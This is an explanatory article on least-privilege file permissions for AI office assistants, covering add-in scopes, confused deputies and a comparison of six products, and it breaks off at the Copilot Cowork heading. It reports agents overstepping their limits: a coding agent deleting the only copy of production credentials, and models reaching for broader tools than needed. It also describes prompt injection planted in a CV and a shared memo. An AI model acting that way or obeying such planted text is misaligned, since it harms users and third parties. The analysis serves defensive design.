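# Least-privilege permissions for AI office assistants: should they edit files beyond the one the user has open?

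## Office assistants, file access and the principle of least privilege

AI assistants are now built into word processors, spreadsheets and slide editors. Earlier ones only proposed wording, but many now change documents directly, so they need a rule about which files they may change. Some makers limit the assistant to the file on screen, others allow it to change every file the user has open, and others allow it to change everything the user's account can edit. The principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, holds that a program should have only the access its present job requires. This is hard to apply to office assistants, mostly because users describe the job in ordinary English.

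An analyst with a budget workbook open asks the assistant to "update the forecast" in it. The same figures also appear in a slide deck for the board, a memo that colleagues share, and a folder of old versions of the budget. The assistant may surely change the workbook, but it is less clear whether it may change the other files. If it changes only the workbook, the board will see outdated figures unless somebody remembers to update the deck. If it changes everything, the old versions will no longer show what the budget used to be, and colleagues will find figures in the memo that they never agreed to. Quite possibly, the analyst had no view about the deck when typing the request.

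### Agents and tool calls

Unlike a chatbot that only answers a question, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by choosing and using tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. In the post's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the company's software flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, even though nobody mentioned that file when the task began.

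A tool call is a single request by the agent to act on something outside itself, such as writing to a cell or moving a file. The language model produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions and returns the results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a text file. That short request takes a search, several retrievals and a write to the user's storage. Without tools, Claude "can read the receipt but not file it", as Anthropic puts it, so the available tools set the outer limit of what an agent can do.

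When an assistant only suggests text, the analyst reads the suggestion and chooses which file to paste it into. An assistant that edits changes the file directly through a tool call. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the user may never have inspected the content of that call. The agent may also have chosen the file.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Teachers still use it. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a university computer security course, reproduces the relevant page in full.

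Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, a reason that has little to do with attackers. It also reduces the number of programs that can interfere with one another, so there are fewer to audit when a privilege is misused. If a wrong figure appears in a board deck that the assistant couldn't edit, whoever looks for the cause has one less program to check.

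Two other principles on the same page apply to office assistants. Fail-safe defaults means starting with no access and listing the conditions that allow it. A mistake in that list tends to block legitimate access, which a user soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows one that should be blocked and may go unnoticed for a long time. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. A design that checks once and remembers the result deserves suspicion because permissions may have changed since the check.

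Organisations rarely follow the principle of least privilege. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. They note that excess access persists because the people who hold it mostly never use it.

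A deeper difficulty is that the principle depends on what counts as the "job". *SkillScope* (2026) cites a similar definition from NIST, the US standards body, which also refers to the minimum that a user or process needs for its assigned tasks. A payroll program's task hardly changes from month to month, but "update the forecast" might mean editing one worksheet or four sets of documents, and least privilege would allow different access for each reading. Someone who favours wide editing rights can therefore accept the principle and argue that the job is wide. The principle alone cannot settle the dispute, but it does mean that whoever wants the extra access must justify it.

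### Confused deputies and ambient authority

A program can pass every access check and still do damage if its authority comes from two places. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The operators gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it write the debugging output over the company's billing records.

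Hardy observed that the compiler's output routine was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. The compiler then had one authority from the operators and another from the user, but could not mark which one a particular write relied on. A confused deputy is a program in this position that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority.

Such accidents are easy under what Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without choosing which credentials to present, and the request succeeds or fails. An office assistant running under the analyst's account can work the same way. When it requests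 the board deck, the file service confirms that the analyst may edit the deck and opens it, even though the analyst never mentioned the deck.

Prompt injection is text planted in a file, web page or message that an AI system treats as instructions. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV for a recruiter's AI system to approve them for interview.

The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C argues that language models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions because they only predict the next piece of text, which makes them "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but the designer of an AI system can only lower the odds of confusion and limit what a confused system can do. In the budget example,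 the weak spot is the shared memo, because anyone who can edit it can add text that may be read by an assistant with the analyst's authority.

### Ability, permission and intention

People who debate office assistants often confuse what the assistant can do, what it is permitted to do, and what the user meant it to do.

Whether an assistant can edit a file is a technical fact. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the operations on resources that it can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. If the assistant has a tool for editing slides and runs under the analyst's account, it can edit the board deck, whether or not anybody planned that.

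Permission is a decision by someone entitled to make it, such as the analyst, the employer or the owner of the deck. A written instruction to leave other files alone withdraws the model's permission to edit them but not its ability to do so. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) lists relying on such instructions instead of hard boundaries among the common mistakes of teams that deploy agents.

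Intention is harder to determine, because no file server stores it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of intent. Expressed intent is the request as the user typed it. Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of the request, for example that the analyst wants the new figures everywhere the old ones appear. Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing rules allow. In this scheme, an inference about the user's wishes may narrow the assistant's authority but never widen it.

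*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that software can check whether an action stays within budget or within a set of permitted files, but can only estimate whether the user wanted the action. No later check can confirm the estimate, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. This is true but perhaps a little strict, since an analyst who opens the deck and objects has supplied good evidence about what "update the forecast" meant. However, the objection comes after the edit, and only if the analyst happens to look.

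An assistant can have permission to do something the user did not intend. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a hypothetical cooking assistant that, when asked for recipes, searches a recipe database and then queries the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read both databases, and the second query seems diligent, but the user asked only for recipes. In a test reported in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a casually worded request to clean up a directory of five files. It deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production credentials, because it misjudged how much the request authorised. An office assistant could make the same mistake with the folder of old budget versions.

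The analyst may also want the memo changed when it belongs to somebody else. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) makes this point with a customer service agent, which deals with many users whose aims conflict and therefore cannot let any one user's wishes determine what that user is permitted to do. Permissions protect third parties as well as the user, so even if the assistant knew exactly what the analyst wanted, it would still not know what it may edit.

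### Reading and writing

Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of access, such as permission to read or permission to write. To update the forecast sensibly in the budget request, the assistant may need to read the memo for the assumptions behind the figures, and last quarter's version to see how the previous update went. But it might need to write to only one worksheet. The phrase "access to your files" in a product description could mean either permission or both.

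Most rankings treat writing as a more serious power than reading. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's rights. The weights are illustrative and deliberately exclude confidentiality, which is counted separately. *Overeager Coding Agents* similarly counts any unauthorised change as an overeager action, but counts unauthorised reading only if it touches a location the researchers had listed beforehand as sensitive. This works well enough for code, where passwords and keys are kept in known places. Such a list would be much harder to draw up for an office, where salaries may be in a spreadsheet with an uninformative name.

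Reading files carries its own risks. Whatever the assistant reads stays in its working context after its permission to read expires. Reading is also how instructions planted in a file reach the assistant.

Agents that start with read access tend to gain write access over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because at first it only needs to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants more write access than it had intended, and nobody revisits the decision. Microsoft advises keeping separate roles, or separate tools, for reading and writing.

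### Why the principle is harder to apply to an agent

The developer of an Android app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it requires, and an outsider can inspect the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed program to inspect and no developer who knows the task in advance. The only guide to the permissions it needs is the request of a user, who often has no training in security. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Once the user has made that request, the minimal permissions are easy to write down, since the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions are different.

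The permissions an assistant needs can also change during a task. For example, it may turn out halfway through to need a second workbook that the forecast draws on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) holds that no user can list every permission beforehand, because new sub-goals emerge along the way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly restates least privilege for agents as the minimum permissions for the current task and context, adjusted as the task evolves.

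Fixed permissions work poorly when an assistant's tasks vary. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools for that repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary but would not allow a later task such as fixing code.

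Limiting an assistant to the right tools is not enough to ensure least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which someone has to define the minimum, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step calls for the chosen tool, and what object the tool acts on. The object matters most for the analyst, because a tool that can update the current forecast spreadsheet can also damage last year's.

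Agents also don't reliably keep to narrower tools when they have them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which was enough for the task. Six of the eleven models they tested used a broader tool in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, and newer models have since replaced some of these. Broader tools were used more often after narrow ones returned errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The kind of excess closest to editing extra files, widening the range of users or systems affected, was generally the rarest.

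*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Employers give staff permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software could compute a fresh set of permissions each time. This advantage over human staff is greatest when the text identifies what the task involves, as "issue 745" does. The analyst's request to "update the forecast" names no file, and the only other evidence the analyst has given of which files it involves is that the budget workbook was open at the time.

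## What technically confines an assistant to the open file

Software can limit the assistant to changing the budget workbook the analyst had open when asking for the new forecast. The assistant may run as an add-in whose commands act only on the document it is opened in, or it may use a credential that the file service accepts for that one file. Alternatively, it may have all of the analyst's access and a written instruction to leave other files alone. The analyst could hardly tell these arrangements apart by watching the screen, because when the assistant works as intended, it changes the workbook and leaves the board deck alone under all three.

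### Office add-ins

An add-in is a program, often from another company, that runs inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint, usually in a pane beside the document. It works on the document through a programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands such as reading a range of cells or inserting text. The developer declares one of five permission levels, and that level determines which commands the add-in can use.

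Microsoft calls the lowest permission level "restricted". It lets an add-in store its own settings and check the current view, but not read the text. "Read document" adds commands to read the document and its properties, and "read all document" gives some further access to its data. "Write document" allows writing without reading, which suits an add-in that only pastes in the results of a database query. "Read/write document" gives access to the whole interface. An assistant that updates a forecast needs this top level because it has to read the old figures and write new ones, and it keeps that access when the next request is only for a summary.

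The five levels determine what an add-in may do to a document, but which document it works on depends on where it runs. Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins* (version from about 2024) explains that an add-in is a web page. On Windows, Office loads the page into a browser component in a separate process, and in the web version of Office the page runs in a sandboxed frame. In both cases, the add-in cannot change the workbook directly. To change a cell, it calls a command, which the runtime (the layer of Office that hosts add-ins) translates into one that Excel carries out. If the call needs a higher level than the developer declared, the runtime blocks it and returns an error. The commands act on the active document, so the add-in cannot edit the board deck even if the model's output calls for updating it.

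However, an add-in can also change files without using these commands. Microsoft notes that an add-in can do almost anything an ordinary web page can, within the browser's usual rules about contacting other sites. It can therefore send a request to its maker's server. If the analyst has separately allowed that server to edit files in Microsoft's cloud storage, the server can change the board deck without any call passing through the runtime.

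### Google's "currentonly" scopes

Google limits what a Docs or Sheets add-on can do through an access token. When a user authorises the add-on, Google issues the token through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The token carries one or more permissions, called scopes, and Google's servers refuse requests that fall outside them.

Many of these add-ons run on Apps Script, Google's scripting platform. According to Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, Apps Script scans an add-on's code and requests the scopes its commands require. As a result, a script that works only on the active spreadsheet may get a scope for reading and changing every spreadsheet in the user's Drive, as Poehnelt explains in *Currentonly Scopes in Google Apps Script*. To prevent this, the developer can add the annotation @OnlyCurrentDoc to the code,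 and Apps Script then tries to request the "currentonly" version of the scope. The consent dialog then refers to "this spreadsheet" rather than "all your Google Sheets spreadsheets".

Poehnelt, who used to work on Google Workspace, also lists where the narrow scope stops working. As intended, a script with this scope cannot open another spreadsheet by its identifier or web address, even if the user could. But the scope also doesn't work with direct calls to the Sheets API, or with "advanced services", which offer functions that the built-in commands lack, even when the script is working on the right file. A developer who needs some complex formatting in the budget workbook may therefore have to request access to every spreadsheet. Switching on an advanced service often overrides the annotation too, so the consent dialog is better evidence of an add-on's reach than a comment in its code.

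A narrow file scope also does not limit where an assistant can send the file's contents. A script needs a separate permission to contact an outside server, and an assistant whose language model runs on such a server will normally have it. That assistant may be unable to change any file except the open workbook but still be able to send the whole workbook to an outside server.

### Grants for single files

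Some tasks need two or three files, which is more than "currentonly" allows but doesn't justify access to everything. For these, Google offers the drive.file scope, which covers "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app", according to its list of scopes for Sheets. Google classes drive.file as recommended and non-sensitive, whereas the scope for all spreadsheets is sensitive and may require the developer to go through verification before publishing. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to replace the scope for the whole of Drive with drive.file and a scope for the app's own folder.

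Apps usually get access under drive.file through the Google Picker, a dialog that looks much like Drive. The app opens the dialog, the user selects a file, and the Picker returns the file's details so the app can work on it. An add-on can instead request drive.file access to the active document alone, using a command described in Google's *Class EditorFileScopeActionResponseBuilder*. Because the Sheets API accepts drive.file, this seems to avoid the problem with direct calls, at least for add-ons that can use the command.

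These grants last longer than the task. Google's instructions for desktop and mobile apps explain how an app can modify files the user gave it access to earlier. If the analyst picks the board deck in March, the assistant may still be able to edit it in June, when the request concerns something else. After a year of picking files this way, the analyst might have given the assistant access to most of their work.

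Microsoft has a shorter-lived permission, Files.ReadWrite.Selected, which lets an app read and write a file for several hours after the user selects it, according to Microsoft's reference list. It is hardly a general solution, since the list marks it as a preview with limited support. According to *Files.ReadWrite.Selected*, a third-party copy of the documentation, it is also limited to work or school accounts and to programs that open Office 365 files, and developers should not use it to call Microsoft's file API directly.

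A separate Microsoft permission with a similar name, Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, relies on administrators. Microsoft describes three steps, all of which are required before the app can access a file. First, an administrator consents to the app holding the permission. Next, someone with sufficient rights assigns the app a role on a particular file, such as "read" or "write". Finally, the app obtains a token that carries the permission. Each role assignment is stored as its own record, so an administrator can delete one without affecting the others.

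This suits a program that maintains the same report every month better than an assistant that receives a new request every few minutes. It also tempts administrators to grant access to whole folders. A grant on a folder covers every file in it, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). If the current budget shares a folder with its old versions, a grant on that folder would also expose the old versions.

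### Choosing a file as a way of granting access

The Picker applies an older idea, that pointing at a file and permitting its use can be a single act. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains this idea with two Unix commands that copy one file to another. If a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program cp receives two names and has to open the files itself. Because it might receive any names, it needs the right to open any file the user can. If the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes the program cat two open connections, so cat needs no right to open files for this job. Ordinary Unix gives both programs all of the user's authority, even though cat doesn't need it here.

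An office assistant that takes requests in English is in the same position as the Unix command cp, which receives file names as text and has to open the files itself. Someone has to work out which file "Update the board deck" refers to, and if the assistant does this itself, it needs access to every file the phrase might mean. Part of the pressure for wide permissions therefore comes from letting users describe files in ordinary language, and would exist even if every task involved only one file.

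A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Researchers who work on capabilities designed a file dialog modeled on the Unix command cat. In NowhereMan's *The Powerbox* (2006), an application starts with almost no access. When the user chooses a file to open or save, the dialog, called the powerbox, also gives the application the capability to use that file. The user sees an ordinary file dialog and no separate permission prompt.

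Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro describe Polaris, an HP Labs prototype that confined existing Windows programs to the files the user opened. Polaris ran Excel under a separate account with almost no rights. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet or selected it in the file dialog, Polaris gave Excel the right to edit that one spreadsheet. Users regularly left macros switched on, because a malicious macro could no longer get at their other files.

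Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended the idea from files to cameras, location and the clipboard. They replaced some of an application's buttons with ones that the system controls, so that pressing "take a picture" both takes the picture and permits the application to receive it. This works only if the user deliberately presses the button, so in their prototype an application could not alter the button's appearance or simulate a click on it, and the button became active only after it had been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds. Their file chooser gave access to the chosen file only to the application that had requested it, and gained no access of its own. Adding the file chooser, the camera button, copy-and-paste and drag-and-drop to Microsoft Word 2010 took about 145 lines of code.

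The team also had evidence that people expect permissions to work this way. It surveyed 186 people about screenshots from Android apps, and most believed that an app could not use a resource before they pressed the relevant button, and should not be able to. They were less strict about location than about the camera or text messages. In a separate check of 100 popular Android apps, only five needed permanent access to anything that belonged to the user. The respondents were mostly men and the questions concerned phones, so the survey is only indirect evidence about spreadsheets. More seriously, those apps had fixed buttons for fixed purposes, while an agent may turn out to need another file halfway through a task, when the user isn't pressing anything.

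### Inherited permissions and separate identities

An assistant with inherited permissions avoids that interruption because it is already allowed to do whatever the user's account may do. Under Microsoft's access rule, when an app acts for a signed-in user, the file service allows only what both the app and the user are permitted to do, so the app can never exceed the user's rights. If the app's permissions cover only the budget workbook, the assistant can edit only that workbook. If they cover all files, the assistant can edit whatever the analyst can, including the board deck and the old budgets.

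Inherited permissions are easy to administer and keep the assistant out of files that the analyst couldn't edit. This offers some protection if the organisation has set its sharing permissions carefully. But an employee's account has permissions for a whole job, and often for several previous ones, so it is a poor guide to what a single request requires.

The alternative is to give the assistant its own identity. Colleagues could then share the budget workbook with it, as they would with a new employee, without sharing the deck. The file's history could also attribute changes to the assistant, whereas an edit made under inherited permissions may appear under the analyst's name.

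AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance for agents on Amazon's cloud, separates four layers of identity. The agent has its own entry in the organisation's directory. It runs under a service role, which sets the broad limits on what it can do. Each task can have temporary credentials with limits specific to that task, and AWS recommends that these last 15 to 60 minutes. If the agent is working for a person, the call also carries that person's identity.

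The last layer guards against the confused deputy problem that Hardy described at Tymshare. Suppose the finance department lets the assistant edit the master budget, and an intern who isn't allowed to edit it asks the assistant to change it. If the file service checks only the assistant's rights, the change goes through. AWS therefore recommends passing the user's identity to the service that holds the data, so that the service can apply the user's limits too. Microsoft's comparison of the two lists has the same effect. The comparison cannot help when an app runs with no user present, which is why Microsoft treats that mode as higher risk.

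### What counts as open

"Edit only the open file" is ambiguous because people use "open" to mean several things. Suppose the analyst has the budget workbook and last quarter's version side by side, and an add-on is running in the budget workbook. As Poehnelt describes it, @OnlyCurrentDoc limits a script to the file in which it is running, so the add-on can't reach last quarter's version even while it is on screen. Google's advice could suggest otherwise, because it tells developers not to use @OnlyCurrentDoc if their add-on needs a spreadsheet that the user doesn't have open.

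Polaris, by contrast, would probably have let an assistant running inside Excel edit both workbooks. Opening each workbook gave Excel the right to edit it, and, as Miller and colleagues point out, every macro inside Excel shares all of Excel's authority. The two systems differ in whether opening a file gives access to the application or to the assistant. Google's approach seems safer here, because the analyst quite likely opened last quarter's figures just to look at them.

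A file in a background tab is even weaker evidence of what the user intends, since it may have been open since last week. If the assistant's access followed whichever tab was in front, an analyst who switched to the shared memo while the assistant was working would move its editing rights from the workbook to the memo. To avoid this, the software has to tie the assistant's access to the file that is open when the user starts the task, and keep it there even if the user switches to another file.

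If an assistant can open files itself, a rule that allows edits to every open file doesn't confine it. It could open the board deck, for example, and would then be allowed to edit it. An open file is evidence of what the user wants only if the user opened it. Roesner and colleagues could treat a click as evidence of the user's wishes because their system prevented applications from generating input for one another. An agent that works by controlling the mouse and keyboard generates such input all the time, so the software needs some other record of whether the user or the assistant opened each file.

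Linked workbooks cause a different difficulty, because editing one can change another. Suppose a board summary takes its revenue figure from the budget workbook by formula. If the assistant changes that figure in the budget, the summary recalculates and its figure changes too, although the assistant never touched the summary. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro use "permission" for direct access to a thing and "authority" for everything a program can bring about, including indirect effects. In these terms, limiting the assistant to the open file gives it permission to edit one workbook but leaves it some authority over every workbook linked to that one. Whoever built the link presumably wanted this, and the analyst's own edits would have had the same effect. However, a list of files the assistant edited would not include the summary.

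Attaching a file to a chat identifies the file clearly, but users usually attach files for the assistant to read. An analyst who attaches last quarter's budget for comparison has given no sign of wanting it changed. The assistant often receives a copy, and editing the copy leaves the original unchanged. Roesner and colleagues handled one-time access similarly, with a system that gave the application a single item but no further access to the place it came from.

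The most awkward case is a file that the user names but hasn't opened, as in "update the forecast and put the new figures in the board deck". Refusing because the deck isn't open would be obtuse. But "the board deck" doesn't identify one file the way a click does, because several presentations may have "board" in the title. Roesner and colleagues let some spoken commands grant access, but only fixed phrases, such as "Take a picture", that the system tied to one resource.

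Google (2024) announced a partial solution for Drive. If the user has supplied a file's identifier in a chat, the developer can pass it to the Picker, which shows that file and prompts the user to grant access. The user confirms once, and the permission covers only that file. Most people don't type file identifiers, but they do paste links, and a link to a Drive file contains its identifier.

It also matters who supplied the name. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, hold that information an agent finds while working can inform its decisions but does not give it authority. A trusted staff directory, for example, can help an agent identify the address of a report's approved recipient, but cannot approve a second recipient. Similarly, if the memo mentions that the board deck uses the same figures, the assistant can tell the analyst, but the memo's author cannot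 permit an edit to the deck on the analyst's behalf.

### Enforced limits and instructed limits

The discussion so far assumes that software outside the model enforces the limit. A developer can instead give the assistant a token for all of the user's files and write "edit only the open file" in its instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* has a separate category for systems with no known means of enforcement, which depend on the agent's best effort to comply. If the shared memo contains planted text telling the assistant to change the board deck, and the model obeys, a "currentonly" scope blocks the edit and returns an error, but an instruction alone does not prevent it.

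In one intermediate arrangement, the assistant's software may hold a broad token but offer the model a single editing tool, which accepts a cell and a value but no file name. The model cannot edit the deck through this tool, whatever it decides. But this limit depends entirely on the developer's own code, because the file service would accept an edit to the deck if one got through. The limit also disappears if the developer later adds a tool that runs scripts or sends web requests with the same token. Zhou and Zhang note that checks on tool calls can miss other ways a tool acts, and that some systems therefore also restrict the tool's processes and network requests. Operating-system sandboxes, common in coding assistants, work at this lower level.

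*How Agents Ask for Permission* surveys 21 research systems, 12 of which enforce their rules without leaving the decision to an AI model. The survey doesn't count a system among the 12 if a language model writes its enforcement code, because planted text can mislead that model too.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial assistant lacks access to other files or has only been instructed to leave them alone. The same survey examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, all closed source, so the researchers had to infer the rules from how the agents behaved. Even if an assistant leaves the board deck alone a hundred times, either explanation could be true. The consent dialog is better evidence, but an assistant built into the editor may never show one.

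## What current office assistants may edit

For an assistant that shows no consent dialog, the best evidence of what it may edit is its maker's documentation. But many help pages are undated, makers revise them without notice, and a list of what an assistant can do often omits what it can't. Still, the documentation from late 2026 is clear enough to compare six products from three companies.

Microsoft makes two office assistants. Edit with Copilot, formerly called Agent Mode, works inside Word and changes the document in place, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*. Copilot Cowork works outside the editors, in a browser or the Copilot app. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, last updated in August 2026, the user describes a task, and Cowork creates the documents, sends the emails and manages the files.

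Anthropic offers add-ins that put Claude inside Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. A similar sidebar for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides entered public beta on 6 October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *You can now open Claude directly in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides*). Anthropic also offers connectors, which link a Google account to the Claude app so that Claude can work on the user's files from there. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes what they can do.

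The sixth product is Gemini, which Google builds into Docs and its other office applications.

| Assistant | Files it can change | Creating, moving and deleting files | Approval of edits | Default, and who can change it | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with Copilot in Word | The open document | Cannot create files | Only when it uses organisational data in a shared document | Edits directly; no administrator setting described | Microsoft, undated |
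| Claude add-ins for Office | Files open with the add-in active | Cannot create, open, close or switch files | None described for edits | Work across files is on for Pro and Max, off for Team and Enterprise; users and organisation owners can change it | Anthropic, undated, revised since October 2026 |
| Claude sidebar in Google's editors | The open file | Not described | Yes, unless the user picks "Accept all edits" | "Ask before edits"; the user can change it | Franzen, October 2026 |
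| Claude's Google connectors | Any Google document, spreadsheet or presentation the user can edit | Can create, share, move and trash files | Yes, except in Auto mode | Depends on plan and mode; owners can restrict members' choices | Anthropic, undated |
| Copilot Cowork | Files in OneDrive and SharePoint that the user can edit | Can create and reorganise files; cannot delete them there | Yes, until the user picks "Don't ask again" | Asks before writing; administrators can disable Cowork | Microsoft, August 2026 |
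| Gemini in Docs and Sheets | The open file | Can create files; from Docs, can also move, rename, copy and share them | Yes | Shows changes or a plan first; no administrator setting for edits described | Google, undated |

### Microsoft's Edit with Copilot

Edit with Copilot has the narrowest editing rights of the six. It can write only to the document the user has open, but it can read much more. It draws on Work IQ, a Microsoft service that connects Copilot to the organisation's files, emails and meetings, and the user can also point to a source by typing a slash and the source's name. In Microsoft's sample request, the user asks Copilot to update a table with numbers from an email. The analyst could open the shared memo and ask Copilot to make its figures match the budget workbook.

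Copilot makes most edits directly in the document, and the user can undo them or return to an earlier version. When an edit uses Work IQ in a shared document, however, Copilot first shows a preview in the chat and waits for the user to confirm, because collaborators might otherwise see something the user didn't mean to share. Copilot therefore needs confirmation to copy even one figure from the analyst's email into the shared memo, though it may rewrite an entire private report without asking.

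Limiting Copilot to one file doesn't protect everything in that file. If Copilot rewrites a paragraph that has a comment attached, the comment may disappear. Word records Copilot's edits as tracked changes only if Track Changes is already on, and Copilot can't turn it on, so anyone who wants a record of each edit has to turn it on before making the request.

Microsoft may not have chosen the one-file limit on principle. It gives no security reason for the limit, and writes that Copilot can't create new files "at this time", which makes the limit sound temporary. People who favour narrow editing rights should therefore be careful about citing it as a precedent. These details apply only to Word. Copilot can also edit in Excel and PowerPoint, where its rules may differ.

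### Anthropic's Office add-ins

Claude's add-ins can change every file open in Excel, PowerPoint or Word if the add-in is active there and the user has turned on "Let Claude work across files". Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes a user who adjusts an assumption in Excel, after which a chart in PowerPoint and a number in a Word memo update too. This is close to what the analyst might want, since "update the forecast" could change both the board deck and the memo if they are open. Claude would not update the deck if the analyst had closed it.

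Claude cannot open files through the add-ins, so it cannot add to the files it can edit. The sidebar shows which other apps are linked to the session, so before typing a request, an attentive user can see roughly what Claude could change. Anthropic's instructions for working across files mention no approval step for edits. In Outlook, however, nothing is sent until the user clicks send.

Working across files is on by default for Pro and Max, the plans individuals buy, and off for Team and Enterprise, the plans organisations buy. According to Anthropic's *Work across Excel, PowerPoint, and Word*, an older help page, an owner of the organisation's account must allow it before members can turn it on, which they must do in each add-in and on each device. Anthropic doesn't explain why the defaults differ, but one likely reason is that several people often depend on an organisation's files. The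 plan is only a rough guide to whether other people depend on the files, since a freelance accountant on a Pro plan may have three clients' books open at once.

Anthropic doesn't support work across apps for organisations that reach Claude through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, or through their own gateway.

Owners who allow it should also know where the add-ins' activity is recorded. It doesn't appear in Enterprise audit logs or data exports. Anthropic's Compliance API, a separate interface for retrieving records, does include it if the organisation has enabled the API. Enterprise administrators can also stream prompts, tool calls and document references to their own systems.

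### Claude in Google's editors and Drive

In Google's editors, Claude's sidebar works on the open file. Franzen reports that it starts in "Ask before edits", which presents changes for approval, and that the user can switch to "Accept all edits" to let Claude finish a longer task without stopping. Revise's *How to use Claude in Google Docs*, a blog post from a competing editor, instead describes the sidebar as editing the document directly unless the user asks for cards to accept or reject. Franzen has no rival product to sell and is probably the more reliable source on the default at launch, but the sidebar is in beta and Anthropic may have changed it since. Users can check their own settings to see which mode is on.

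The sidebar may also reach beyond the open file. Users keep the connectors they have elsewhere in Claude. In Franzen's example, Claude assembles a presentation from customer records in Salesforce and call notes in Google Drive, but only reads those sources. It is unclear whether a connector that can change files also works from the sidebar.

The connectors have the widest access of Anthropic's three products. Once a user links a Google account to the Claude app and turns on the connectors for Docs, Sheets and Slides, Claude can edit any file of those types that the account can edit. Users often start by pasting a link to one file, but the permission covers the whole account. Anthropic's *Google Drive* lists eleven tools for the Drive connector, five of which copy, create, update, share or trash files. Anthropic promises that Claude retrieves only the minimum information it needs, but doesn't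 explain what enforces this, and the account's permissions would allow Claude to retrieve far more.

Claude asks before each action by default, except in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's approval. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve actions themselves can switch to Manual, or set a tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the connectors before anyone can use them. Owners also decide whether members may let Claude share, move or trash files without asking each time.

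Google may block Claude until the organisation's Google administrator marks it as a trusted app, and that one approval covers both Drive and live editing in all three editors. An organisation that wanted Claude to search Drive but never edit a spreadsheet would have to use the settings in Claude, which control each connector separately.

Claude and the user can edit the same Google file at the same time. Claude rereads the current content before each change, but Anthropic still advises checking the result in a busy file. Several colleagues might well be typing in the shared memo while Claude updates the figures.

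### Copilot Cowork

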